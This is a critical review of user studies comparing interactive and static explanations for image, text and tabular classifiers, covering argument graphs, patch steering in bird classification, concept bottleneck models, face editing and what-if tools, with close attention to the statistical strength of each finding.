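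The trust ratings have a different problem, which is that the study didn't measure whether trust fell when it should. All three explanations accompanied the same prediction from the same classifier, so any extra trust must have come from the display. That trust may have been mostly deserved, since the predictions were so confident, but word clouds and coloured arrows would look just as attractive next to an error. With the plates of food, more trust went with fewer errors caught.

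Albini and colleagues suggest that people liked the DAX more because of its word clouds and interactivity. The study can't separate these two explanations, because the DAX differed from LIME and SHAP in having hidden units, clouds and clicks all at once. The researchers add that interactive versions of LIME and SHAP might not give more insight, since those explanations are flat. That may be true, but they didn't test it. They also didn't run the simplest comparison, between their clickable graph and the same graph with every cloud already expanded. The five tasks don't help isolate the effect of clicking either, since the researchers had already selected the clouds and phrases for people to judge.

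Albini and colleagues suspect that DAX failed to beat LIME on trust because participants lacked expertise, and that expert users would benefit more. Experts could just as easily benefit less, since they know more ways a neat picture of a network can mislead.

### Doctors and short written arguments

Some evidence on experts comes from medicine, though they were experts in the subject matter and not in AI. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to judge explanations of a diagnosis. On average, the physicians rated their experience with this kind of diagnosis at 4 out of 5 and their experience with AI at 1.71.

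The patients had all briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a syncope (an ordinary faint or one caused by the heart) and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The classifier was a Bayesian network, a model that connects risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities. Liedeker and colleagues turned its predictions into three kinds of written argument by filling in fixed templates:

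- An attribution argument gives two features that favour the diagnosis. It might say that the patient most likely had an epileptic seizure because they bit their tongue and were confused afterwards.
- A counterfactual argument says which features would have to differ for each of the other two diagnoses to become the most likely.
- An exclusion argument gives two features that rule out each of the other diagnoses.

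These arguments include supporters and attackers, as an argument graph does, but they were not presented as a graph. The doctors read fixed text in an online survey and could not click on or change anything.

Each doctor read ten real cases, which took about an hour and a half in total. For each case, they first made their own diagnosis and explained it in their own words. They then rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensible, plausible and complete each of the three arguments was, and whether they would use a similar argument with a colleague.

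The attribution arguments scored best for comprehensibility and plausibility. All three kinds had median comprehensibility scores above 3, but the doctors found none of them very complete. Liedeker and colleagues had expected the counterfactual and exclusion arguments to seem more complete because they also covered the alternative diagnoses. Most doctors gave low scores to using any of the three with a colleague.

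The form of the arguments can't fully explain this reluctance, because the doctors gave low marks to exclusion arguments from a machine but often used exclusion themselves. When they wrote their own explanations, they most often called the case a typical example of its diagnosis. Excluding the other diagnoses was the second most common pattern, and listing symptoms was the third.

In interviews afterwards, the doctors said they had not been told how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every case, because they thought difficult or ambiguous cases needed different explanations from simple ones. Some wanted more material, such as graphics and statistics, while others worried about having too much to take in. A clickable display might satisfy both groups by hiding details until someone asks for them. Liedeker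 and colleagues raised interactive explanations in the interviews but don't report what the doctors thought of them. They do mention that clinicians using an earlier argument-based medical system sometimes preferred text to graphs and fewer explanations to more.

With eight raters, the differences between the three kinds of argument are only suggestive. The choice of features may also have raised the ratings of the attribution arguments. If LIME's two most important features weren't among those that medical experts had marked as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less important features that were. This makes an argument more plausible but less faithful, because the doctors wouldn't have found out if the model had relied on something medically irrelevant. The cut-off in the DAX experiments also leaves out strange reasons, but it does so by selecting predictions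 instead of editing the reasons.

The ratings also don't show whether the arguments helped anyone diagnose a patient, because the doctors gave their diagnoses before they saw any argument. In eight of the ten cases, all the doctors were right, so there was hardly any room for improvement even if they had been able to change their diagnoses.

### Debates as text and as graphs

*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) studies graphs whose nodes are sentences from debates between people rather than word clouds, and it involves no classifier. If a clickable graph doesn't help people with arguments they can read, it is unlikely to help much when they have to guess what the arguments are.

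They took ten debates from the website ProCon.org, on subjects such as abortion, zoos and whether tablets should replace textbooks. They marked up each one by hand as a graph, with conclusions, claims and premises as nodes, and arrows for support, attack and two finer kinds of disagreement. Clicking a node darkened it to mark it as visited. Each premise was labelled with its type, such as an appeal to expert opinion, and came with questions for testing that type of argument. Each claim had one slider for how relevant it was and another for how far the user agreed with it. The program added up these scores and displayed an overall verdict on the debate, which changed as the user moved the sliders.

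The text version was one long page with a single slider for overall agreement. The 25 participants, all postgraduates in engineering, used the text version for one debate and then the graph for another. These are the median results, except in the rows that count people:

| | Text | Graph | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who liked the format | 9 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 0.005 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 64.33 | 48.33 | 0.01 |
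| Efficiency rating, from −3 to 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.036 |
| Time spent | 11 min 13 s | 13 min 5 s | 0.015 |
| Recall of claims, from 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.247 |
| People who changed their position | 10 of 25 | 13 of 25 | Not tested |

People clearly preferred the graph, and the median rating rose from 3 to 6 out of 7. The count of people who liked it is slightly too high, because Mardah and colleagues included neutral ratings of 4. Among the workload measures, mental demand changed most, falling from 300 to 120 out of 500.

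The measures that didn't depend on opinion showed no clear advantage for the graph. People spent almost two minutes longer on it, although they rated it as more efficient. They didn't recall the claims significantly better, and the size of the changes in their positions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.29). A change of position wouldn't show better understanding anyway, since people can be persuaded of a worse view.

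The recall test may have been too crude to detect a benefit. It scored how much the wording of people's answers overlapped with the original claims, so a good paraphrase could get a low score. Medians of 0.07 and 0.10 out of 1 suggest that nearly everyone scored poorly. The test also relied on memory, and a person may judge an argument well while reading it and later forget its wording.

Mardah and colleagues accept that the two formats had similar effects on memory, but still conclude that the graph led to more critical reading. Their main evidence is a task in which people ticked the critical questions they thought the graph had used. People who were less familiar with a topic ticked more questions (a correlation of −0.42, p = 0.038). But only the graph version had this task, so it can't show that the graph made anyone more critical than the text did. This correlation was also one of four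 they tested with the number of questions ticked, and the other three were close to zero.

The results are also uncertain because everyone read the text first. By the time they reached the graph, they had practised the recall test and knew it was coming. This should have given the graph an advantage on recall, so the lack of a clear difference is stronger evidence against a recall benefit from the graph. The order could also have affected the ratings, since people may welcome a colourful graph after 11 minutes with a long page of text. Giving half of the participants the graph first would have addressed both problems.

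As with DAX, the study doesn't show whether clicking had any effect, because the graph had structure, colours, critical questions and separate sliders for each claim that the text lacked. Testing a static picture of the graph as well would have shown how much of the preference came from the layout alone.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of recommendation systems also found a difference between preference and understanding. People considered graphs more usable and intuitive than scores for individual features, but written explanations sometimes gave them a better objective understanding.

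Mardah and colleagues also noticed that people reading the text took longer over debates with more words, while the time people spent on the graph had no clear relation to its number of nodes. They take this as a hint that graphs may work better for long arguments. People may instead skip parts of a large graph. On the simplest topic, the fastest participant had already formed a view and didn't read all the premises.

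## Choosing where an image classifier looks, and other ways to steer its explanation

Clicking a node in an argument graph reveals more of a finished explanation but doesn't change the prediction. Some image interfaces let users choose which patches of a photograph the classifier compares, overrule a feature it detected, or edit the picture, and then show a new prediction. Researchers have compared some of these interactions with static versions that contain almost the same information. Albini and colleagues didn't make that comparison for DAX's clickable heatmaps.

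### Matching a bird to other birds

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built an image classifier called CHM-Corr, which labels a photograph by comparing it with labelled training images. For a photograph of a bird, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the whole photograph into a list of numbers, and the program finds the 50 training images with the most similar lists.
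2. The program divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. For each of the 49 patches, a second network finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50 images.
3. For each training image, the program keeps the patches of the photograph that most resemble that image as a whole. It then adds up the similarity scores of the five best-matching pairs.
4. It ranks the 50 images by this total and predicts the commonest species among the top 20.

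The classifier's confidence is the predicted species' share of those 20 images, so 12 images out of 20 would give 60 per cent.

The explanation shows up to five training images of the predicted species, with boxes around the matching patches. These matches determine the ranking, so the boxes show part of the calculation instead of an estimate made afterwards. But the screen leaves out the other species among the top 20 images. If 11 images show a Summer Tanager and nine show a Cardinal, the user sees only tanagers. Like the guitar display in DAX, this explanation shows supporters but no attackers.

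The boxes alone seem to help people judge the classifier's labels for birds. Nguyen and colleagues asked laypeople to accept or reject labels, half of which were wrong, with about 60 people using each version. People who saw the training images with boxes judged 69.72 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 65.72 per cent for those who saw the images without boxes. With photographs of everyday objects, the boxes made no clear difference (77.23 per cent with them and 77.56 per cent without).

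Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the classifier would do better with patches that people consider important. When they replaced the automatic choice in step 3 with five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and tail, accuracy on the test photographs fell from 83.3 to 81.5 per cent. With 10 or 15 body parts, it was about 82.3 per cent. A person who chose different patches for each photograph might do better.

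### Letting the user choose the patches

Nguyen, Taesiri, Kim and Nguyen (2024) then built CHM-Corr++, which lets people make that choice. One motive was that CHM-Corr sometimes matches patches of background, which mean little to a user. The user selects cells in the 7 by 7 grid, and the program re-ranks the training images using only those patches. It then shows a new prediction and new matching examples. The user can repeat this as often as they like.

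In one example, the photograph shows a Cardinal. When the patches cover only the body, the classifier predicts "Summer Tanager", another red bird. When the user adds the beak, the prediction changes to "Cardinal". The user learns that the first prediction depended on leaving out the beak.

After steering, the user must still accept or reject the *original* label, here "Summer Tanager". Steering can therefore help only by giving the user better evidence about that label. Someone who steers the classifier to the correct species, "Cardinal", gets credit only for rejecting "Summer Tanager".

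The researchers recruited 18 people who knew about machine learning and explanation methods, most of them master's or doctoral students. The study used 600 bird photographs, half of which CHM-Corr had labelled correctly, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants made decisions in sets of 20 and could complete several sets. They completed 28 sets with the static explanation and 42 with the interactive one, a total of 1,400 decisions. With the interactive version, they steered the classifier 1.93 times on average after seeing its first answer.

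| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The interactive version hardly changed any of these figures. People accepted about 40 per cent of the wrong labels with either version, so steering didn't noticeably reduce over-reliance.

This comparison is much closer than the one between DAX and LIME, because both versions used the same classifier, style of explanation and pool of photographs. The interactive version did show extra content, since each round of steering produced a new prediction and new examples. That content could have explained a gain in accuracy, but accuracy barely changed.

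### What people made of a changed answer

The averages conceal two opposite effects. The CHM-Corr++ researchers also report accuracy according to what happened when people steered. The static figures in the first row provide a rough baseline:

| What the user saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static explanation | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Steering left the answer unchanged | 90.80% | 52.55% |
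| Steering changed it to a wrong answer | 75.21% | 62.11% |
| Steering changed it to the right answer | Not applicable | 65.43% |

When steering didn't change the classifier's label, people trusted it, whether or not it was right. They accepted more right labels than people with the static version, but also missed more mistakes. When steering changed the label, people became more suspicious of the original one. This helped them reject wrong labels but also led them to reject about a quarter of the right ones.

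A changed answer is some evidence of a mistake, because steering changed wrong answers at least twice as often as right ones. The accuracy for all right labels, 86.79 per cent, is a weighted average of 90.80 per cent for unchanged answers and 75.21 per cent for changed ones, which implies that steering changed the answer in about 26 per cent of those cases. For wrong labels there are three outcomes to weigh, so the same reasoning gives only a range, between 53 and 72 per cent.

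However, this evidence isn't strong enough to rely on by itself. A user who rejected every label that changed under steering and accepted every label that didn't would accept about 74 per cent of right labels and reject 53 to 72 per cent of wrong ones. Their decision accuracy would be between 63 and 73 per cent, at best about the same as participants achieved with the static explanation. To do better, they would have to combine the change with other evidence, such as how closely the bird resembles the training images.

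They would also need to judge whether the new answer was more plausible than the old one, which participants may have found difficult. Participants rejected wrong labels only 3.3 percentage points more often when steering led to the right species than when it led to another wrong one. These two groups together included fewer than 300 decisions, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The table doesn't prove that a changed answer *caused* people to reject a label. A correct label that changes easily probably belongs to a bird that resembles another species, and people might have doubted that label without steering. Users also chose the patches themselves, so someone who already suspected a mistake may have kept trying new ones until the answer changed. Replaying one person's steering for someone else would help separate these possibilities.

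### How large a benefit the study could have missed

The CHM-Corr++ paper reports a p-value of 0.749 for the 0.89-point difference between the two versions. The difference is well within what chance would produce, but the p-value doesn't show how large the true effect might be.

A confidence interval is more informative. The accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 12.36 points for the 28 static sets and 10.42 points for the 42 interactive sets. The standard error of the difference is therefore

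√(12.36² ÷ 28 + 10.42² ÷ 42) ≈ 2.84 points.

The 95 per cent interval around the 0.89-point gain runs from roughly −4.8 to 6.6 points, so steering might have lowered accuracy by almost 5 points or raised it by 6 or 7.

This calculation assumes that the standard deviations describe sets of 20 decisions and that the 70 sets are independent, which fits the reported p-value. But only 18 people completed those sets, an average of almost four each, and a person who does well on one set will probably do well on the next. If each person used only one version and always performed at the same level, the study would contain little more information than 18 separate scores, and the interval would run from about −11 to 13 points. If many people used both versions, comparing each person's results across versions could narrow this interval, but the researchers don't report such an analysis.

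Even on the favourable assumption, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was about 8 points or more. In the earlier study, adding boxes to the training images improved laypeople's accuracy by 4 points. Steering could help as much as the boxes did, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

The estimate for wrong labels is even less precise. The difference was −0.74 points, and the same method gives an interval from about −9 to 8, so steering could have reduced over-reliance by about 8 points or increased it by about 9.

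The study didn't measure other possible benefits. Participants didn't predict how the classifier would label a new photograph, so the study may have missed things they learned about its behaviour that didn't help with these decisions. It also didn't test whether people could use steering to find the right species. The participants all understood machine learning. Birdwatchers might get more from steering because they know which parts distinguish two similar species and could tell whether the new answer was an improvement.

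### Two explanations for the result

The CHM-Corr++ researchers suggest that steering could do little to help on this task. Most birds are clearly visible in the centre of the photograph, so the classifier's automatic choice of patches is usually good enough. They expect steering to be more useful in cluttered scenes, where the classifier may compare the wrong objects. The earlier experiment with body parts supports this view, since replacing the automatic patches made the classifier slightly less accurate.

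Their other explanation is that the classifier has faults that no choice of patches can correct. Steering only reorders the 50 training images found in step 1. If none of them shows the right species, the user can never reach the right answer. In the researchers' example, CHM-Corr first labels a Chipping Sparrow as a Baird's Sparrow. As the user tries different patches, the label changes to Clay-colored Sparrow, then Vesper Sparrow, then Savannah Sparrow. These four different answers give the user good reason to distrust the classifier, but the correct one never appears.

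Both explanations are plausible, but they mostly concern whether steering can correct the label, which is only part of the problem. If a classifier always reached the right species once people steered it away from a wrong one, and people reacted as they did in this study, they would reject 65.43 per cent of wrong labels instead of 59.39. Their overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points. They would still accept more than a third of the wrong labels, because they would see two species names and often not know which to believe.

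Steering might also remove a useful warning that a label may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that laypeople rejected more of CHM-Corr's labels partly because some boxes surrounded uninformative background. A user who moves the patches onto the bird will get a tidier explanation even if the label is still wrong. This could partly explain why people trusted answers that stayed the same after they steered, although neither study tested it.

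### Switching named features on and off

A concept bottleneck model lets users disagree with a classifier more directly than choosing patches does. Its first stage detects named features, called concepts, such as "striped chest", and its second stage predicts the class from those concepts alone. The model resembles an argument graph with one hidden level, except that researchers name each hidden node in advance, so users don't have to guess the name from a picture.

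Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 342 people who had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The screen showed six concepts, three for each species, each in its own box. A box was blue if the model had detected its concept. One group could only look at the boxes. Another could click a box to switch its concept on or off and see whether the predicted species changed. A third group saw only the predicted label, and a fourth got no help.

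Each person classified ten photographs, and the model was wrong about two of them. These are the shares that people classified correctly:

| Help from the model | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | About 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | About 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | About 50% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

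The approximate figures are derived from the other two columns. People did significantly better with either version that included concepts than with no help, but not significantly better than with the label alone. The difference between fixed and clickable concepts was far from significant. In a parallel study with emails, people scored 83 per cent with either version.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two formats for images because both groups began with the same screen. It also involved many more people than the CHM-Corr++ study. But given the reported odds ratio and its standard error, clicking could still have raised or lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

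Interaction looks more encouraging in the last column, where people with clickable concepts resisted about 60 per cent of the model's mistakes, compared with about 50 per cent for people with fixed concepts. If the gap is real, clickable concepts reduce over-reliance by a worthwhile amount. But each person saw only two mistakes, and the difference wasn't significant even before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People with no help seem to have done best on the photographs the model got wrong, which is unsurprising because they had no wrong label to follow.

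People used the boxes to switch a concept in 33 per cent of cases where the model had detected it wrongly, and in 5 per cent of cases where the model was right. In an exploratory analysis of photographs that the model had labelled correctly, people with fixed concepts followed the label less often when more of the concepts were wrong. People with clickable concepts didn't show this pattern. This may be because they could correct a small mistake and see that the label stayed the same, which people with fixed concepts couldn't check.

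Of the 86 people with clickable concepts, 30 never clicked. Those who did averaged 86 per cent, significantly better than the label-only group (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that active use is important to get the full benefit. But people who choose to click may simply be more careful, and the fixed-concept group's average still includes its careless members. Even with the non-clickers excluded, the clickable group did not score significantly higher than the fixed-concept group, which averaged 82 per cent.

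Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the gain, but doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out the non-clickers made no comparable difference in the email study. Their point is fair but not decisive, because careful people may gain more from close inspection when a task depends on visible details, such as a bird's chest, than when it depends on vague features, such as an email's tone. Requiring everyone to try at least one click would help settle the question.

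### When doctors correct a model's concepts

A smaller study shows how easily the choice to interact can confuse the results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from ten photographs each. The model detected clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change the value of each concept with a slider, which updated the model's diagnosis.

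Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 65.6 per cent of those cases and 81.8 per cent of the others. The model diagnosed 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. Furby and colleagues infer that the sliders helped people trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. It is at least as likely that people moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

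Accuracy, which should be a better guide than agreement, hardly differed between participants who used the sliders (78.6 per cent) and those who didn't (78.0 per cent). With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction. It also had no fixed version for comparison, because all the participants had access to the sliders.

Furby and colleagues also tested 104 mostly non-expert blackjack players, who used a model that read images of cards and recommended a move. Editing the concepts was associated with *more* agreement with the model, but again no significant gain in accuracy. Among people with the more accurate of two models, the group with fixed concepts averaged 91.0 per cent. Those who also had sliders averaged 83.8 per cent if they used them and 86.6 per cent if they didn't. Each of these groups had at most 13 people, so the differences may be due to chance,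 but they don't support the idea that sliders are better than a fixed list.

The skin study also had a similar result to the experiment with birds' body parts. The doctors' corrections generally made the model's concepts as accurate as before or more so, but its diagnoses didn't improve to match. Furby and colleagues suggest that the weights the model's second stage had learned for the concepts differ from the importance people attach to those concepts. A user who corrects a concept and then sees the diagnosis get worse has learned something true about the model, but might also wrongly conclude that the correction was a mistake.

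### Editing a face

The best argument for altering an image is that it can reveal the influence of features that heatmaps can't show. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) examined a network that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. Four heatmap methods all highlighted mainly the area around the mouth, as a person would expect. But when the researchers edited the faces, darker skin pushed the score towards "not smiling" and more makeup pushed it towards "smiling", even when the expression stayed almost the same. In some photographs, closing an open mouth barely lowered the smiling score.

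Heatmaps are poor at revealing this sort of bias because they show where the network is sensitive, but not which changes there would affect its output. A highlighted cheek could mean that the network responds to the cheek's shape, its colour or the makeup on it. A user who expects the network to use the mouth will also find a highlighted mouth reassuring, and may not investigate further.

Convincing edits to photographs are hard to make by hand, so the interface uses a second network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. The program first finds a list that reproduces the original face. The user then mixes in parts of the lists for other faces, and the program arranges the results by the classifier's score. To test whether makeup affects the score, for example, the user would pick a second face of similar age and angle but with more makeup.

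An edit can still change more than the user intended. Kirchler and colleagues admit they couldn't always separate skin tone from lighting. They criticise an automatic method for the same problem, because its "makeup" control also altered facial hair and face shape. They argue a person can at least inspect each edited picture and discard the bad ones. That helps with obvious faults, such as an unintended beard, but less with subtle ones that the classifier might be sensitive to.

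The evidence consists of the researchers' own case studies, which didn't test whether other people would discover the same biases. It also shows the value of editing the image more clearly than the value of letting each user make the edits. Kirchler and colleagues print their findings as rows of edited faces with a score above each, so a reader can see the effect of makeup without using the tool. Interaction helped identify which edits were worth showing, but once someone has found them, a static page may be enough for everyone else.

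### Sliders, hover labels and editable birds

Panigrahi and colleagues compared revealing and altering interactions in the same study. They asked 24 people to try three kinds of explanation for a bird's label: a heatmap, a bar chart of named concepts, and a set of matching image regions called prototypes. Each kind came in four versions, which makes 12 displays:

- The static version showed the whole explanation at once.
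- Filtering added a slider that hid the less important parts.
- Overlays added information when the user hovered over something. On the heatmap, for example, hovering over part of the bird displayed its name.
- Counterfactuals let the user edit the bird through six menus, such as one that turned a red wing blue, and updated the prediction and explanation.

Filtering and overlays are revealing interactions, while the counterfactual version is an altering one. The participants all had academic or research affiliations. Half knew machine learning well and half knew birds well, with six people in each of the four combinations. They had about two minutes with each display before answering questions about it.

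People liked overlays best, preferring them to the static version (p < 0.01) and the editable version (p = 0.02). They also found it easier to connect the explanation to parts of the photograph with overlays than with any other version. In interviews, 18 people said they liked overlays. One participant felt that overlays contained more information than the static version but were easier to take in.

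This preference may be mostly due to the labels rather than the hovering, since the static heatmap and prototypes had none. People had a separate guide to the parts of a bird, but eight of them said that overlays let them find the names quickly. They might have liked labels printed beside the bird just as much. Similarly, six people liked how filtering with the slider sorted the bird's parts by importance, but a static list could be sorted that way too.

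The filtering results also show that interviews and ratings can conflict. Twelve people said the slider made explanations less overwhelming because they controlled how much they saw. But in the questionnaire, people agreed more strongly that there was too much information with filtering than with the static version (p = 0.015). Perhaps they liked the control but found it one more thing to deal with.

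Reactions to the editable birds were more mixed. People rated this version as having too much information more often than any other, and 12 described it as overwhelming. An edit could change the picture, the explanation and the prediction together, and 11 people struggled to tell which change had caused which. Most dealt with this by changing one part of the bird at a time and restoring it before trying the next, which they did in 61 of the 72 trials.

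But editing also helped people in ways the other versions didn't. Twenty of the 24 participants said it helped them understand the model's reasoning in general, and some wanted to try it on other birds. It also corrected misunderstandings of the bar chart, which crossed out any concept that didn't appear in the photograph. Sixteen people found the static chart confusing. Six participants came to read it more accurately by changing a part of the bird in the editor and watching the bars move.

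That is a benefit, although a one-line legend ("crossed out: not in this photograph") could have prevented this confusion. Editing is more valuable when the designer can't predict what people will misunderstand.

Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant differences in ratings of what they call the model-understanding statement, so the ratings give no evidence that any version improved understanding of the model. The questionnaire had only three statements, and two concerned the amount of information and the connection to the photograph, so the model-understanding statement must be the third, "It was difficult to read the explanation." Even a significant difference on that statement would have been weak evidence of understanding.

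### Design advice from mock-ups

Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers stop users from making several edits at once, so that the effect of each is clear. They also recommend limiting the number of possible edits and results so that people can explore them all, and making the initial screen good enough to use without interaction.

The last recommendation fits the other studies well. About a third of the people with clickable concepts never clicked, and five of the 12 dermatology participants never moved a slider, so these people saw only the default screen.

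Allowing one edit at a time would reduce the 64 possible birds to seven, the original and six variations. This would suit the way most participants already worked. It would also make a fair static control easy to build, because all seven birds and their predictions would fit on a page. If people did just as well with that page, there would be little reason to build the menus.

But single edits can hide how features work together. Suppose a classifier predicts "Cardinal" if a bird has either a crest or a red wing. If a bird has both, removing the crest doesn't change the prediction, and neither does changing the wing's color. A user limited to one edit at a time would conclude that neither feature matters. A better design might let users combine two edits once they have seen each alone.

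The advice also rests on mock-ups, which Panigrahi and colleagues used to control exactly what each participant saw. This was a sensible way to compare sliders, labels and menus, and people's complaints about too many simultaneous changes would probably apply to a working system. But the study can't show whether anyone understood a real classifier better, because the 20 people who said that editing helped them understand the model's reasoning were describing how a prepared display responded to them.

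A working classifier could be harder to learn from than the mock-ups. Its heatmap might shift for no obvious reason after a small edit, and an edit might change the lighting as well as the wing, as happened with some of the faces. It might also give four wrong answers in a row, as CHM-Corr did with the Chipping Sparrow. The mock-ups avoided these problems because they used 12 clear photographs and explanations of similar difficulty, so people may have reacted more favourably to editing than they would with a real system.

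## Changing the input to a text or table classifier

Text and tables are easier to edit cleanly than photographs, because deleting a word from a biography leaves the other words unchanged. An edited input can still be unrealistic, for example if a user lowers a defendant's age to 18 but leaves 20 earlier arrests in place.

Tools for such edits are common. *PRAXA* (2025) draws on 141 publications to describe what-if analysis, the practice of changing an input to see how the output responds. Liu, Lai and Tan built interfaces for this kind of analysis on tables and text. Their table interface shows a person's record beside an editable copy. The user changes numbers with sliders and categories with buttons or menus, and the program updates the prediction. In the text interface, the user clicks a word to delete it and clicks again to restore it, and a slider sets how many words the program highlights.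 Both interfaces also list the weight the classifier gives each feature.

### A what-if sequence

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a defendant will break the terms of release before trial. It adds 2 if the defendant has missed court before and 0.2 for each earlier arrest, then subtracts 0.05 for each year of age. A positive total means "will violate". The defendant is 30, has three earlier arrests and has missed court before, so the total is 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. The user tries four edits, restoring the original record before each one:

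| Edit | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | Will violate |
| Never missed court | −0.9 | Will not violate |
| Age 50 | 0.1 | Will violate |
| No earlier arrests | 0.5 | Will violate |
| Age 50 and no earlier arrests | −0.5 | Will not violate |

Someone who saw only the predictions and stopped after three edits would conclude that age and arrests don't matter. The totals show that they do. Changing the age lowers the total by 1, removing the arrests lowers it by 0.6, and doing both lowers it by 1.6. This classifier is linear, so each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. A user who can see the total can therefore learn everything about the classifier from single edits.

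In a network with hidden units, even the total can mislead. Suppose *job* is 1 if the defendant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and *address* is 1 if the defendant has a fixed address and 0 otherwise. A single hidden unit computes *job* + *address* − 1 and turns negative sums into zero. The total is 1 minus twice the unit's activation. For a defendant with neither a job nor an address, the total is 1. Adding just one of them brings the unit's sum to 0, so the total stays at 1. Adding both raises the activation to 1, and the total falls to −1. As with the Cardinal's crest and red wing, trying each edit alone would suggest that neither feature matters.

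The user has to find such a pair by trial and error. Seven features form 21 pairs, but a biography with 60 different words has 1,770. Liu and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could propose edits automatically, because people may struggle to think of useful ones.

Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used linear classifiers in their main experiments, so those experiments can't show whether people discover interactions between features. With a linear classifier, a user can calculate the effect of any change to the input from the list of weights. Editing the input might make the weights easier to grasp, but it gives the user no further information.

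### Defendants and biographies

Liu and colleagues compared interactive and static explanations on three tasks. They trained each classifier on only part of the data, then tested people on both cases similar to the training data and kinds of cases missing from it. They suspected that earlier experiments had favoured the AI by testing it only on familiar kinds of cases, and that people might contribute more where the classifier was weaker.

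| | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Seven facts about a defendant | Seven facts about a defendant | A short online biography |
| Prediction | Breaking release terms before trial | Reoffending within two years | One of five professions |
| Familiar cases | Aged 25 or over | Aged 26 or over | At least 281 characters |
| Unfamiliar cases | Under 25 | Under 26 | Shorter texts |
| Classifier alone, familiar | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
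| Classifier alone, unfamiliar | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| People alone, familiar | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| People alone, unfamiliar | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the two tasks about defendants.

Each participant studied a few training examples and then judged 20 cases, ten of each kind. One group had no help at any stage. The others had static or interactive explanations during training, then no help, static help or interactive help while judging. Each of the six combinations had 216 people per task, for a total of 3,888.

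The static version coloured the important features or words and, during the judging stage, showed the predicted label. The interactive version added the editing tools and the numerical weights. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of interaction, although a benefit could also have come from the weights.

Interactive explanations did not make people statistically significantly more or less accurate than static ones in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. For the biographies, people who had help while judging were more accurate than people who didn't, but whether the help was interactive made no clear difference. For the defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six groups, including people who had no help.

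This null result is more informative than the ones for images because the study was much larger. With 216 people per group and ten cases of each kind, chance would give the difference between two groups a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even after a correction for comparing many groups, the study had a good chance of detecting a true difference of 5 or 6 points, and it included three tasks where one could appear. It could still have missed a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

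People also failed to beat the classifier significantly. Every group was less accurate than the classifier alone on familiar cases, though the gap narrowed on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar ICPSR cases, people who had interactive training and then judged the cases without help were the most accurate relative to the classifier. People might learn more from an explanation when they have no label to follow, but the difference could easily be chance.

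### Over-reliance and perceived usefulness

Interactive explanations didn't significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any task, although Liu and colleagues had expected people who could test the classifier to accept fewer of its mistakes. In ICPSR, people who had interactive help throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, but not significantly more often than people who had static help throughout.

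Whether a case resembled the classifier's training data mattered more than whether people could interact with the classifier. In ICPSR, every group agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young, and some COMPAS groups showed the same pattern. At least part of the ICPSR pattern must come from how people judge young defendants, because it also held for participants who never saw a prediction. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that people noticed when the classifier was less reliable. In BIOS, people who had help from the classifier agreed with wrong predictions about equally often for long and short texts.

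For the defendant datasets, ICPSR and COMPAS, significantly more people described the help as useful when it was fully interactive than when it was fully static. The difference was not significant in BIOS. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tools made an unfamiliar and difficult task seem easier. If so, the ratings reflect how the task felt, since accuracy didn't change.

Liu and colleagues also asked people which three features had most influenced their own predictions about defendants. In the ICPSR dataset, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and earlier convictions less often. In the COMPAS dataset, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction may reinforce human biases.

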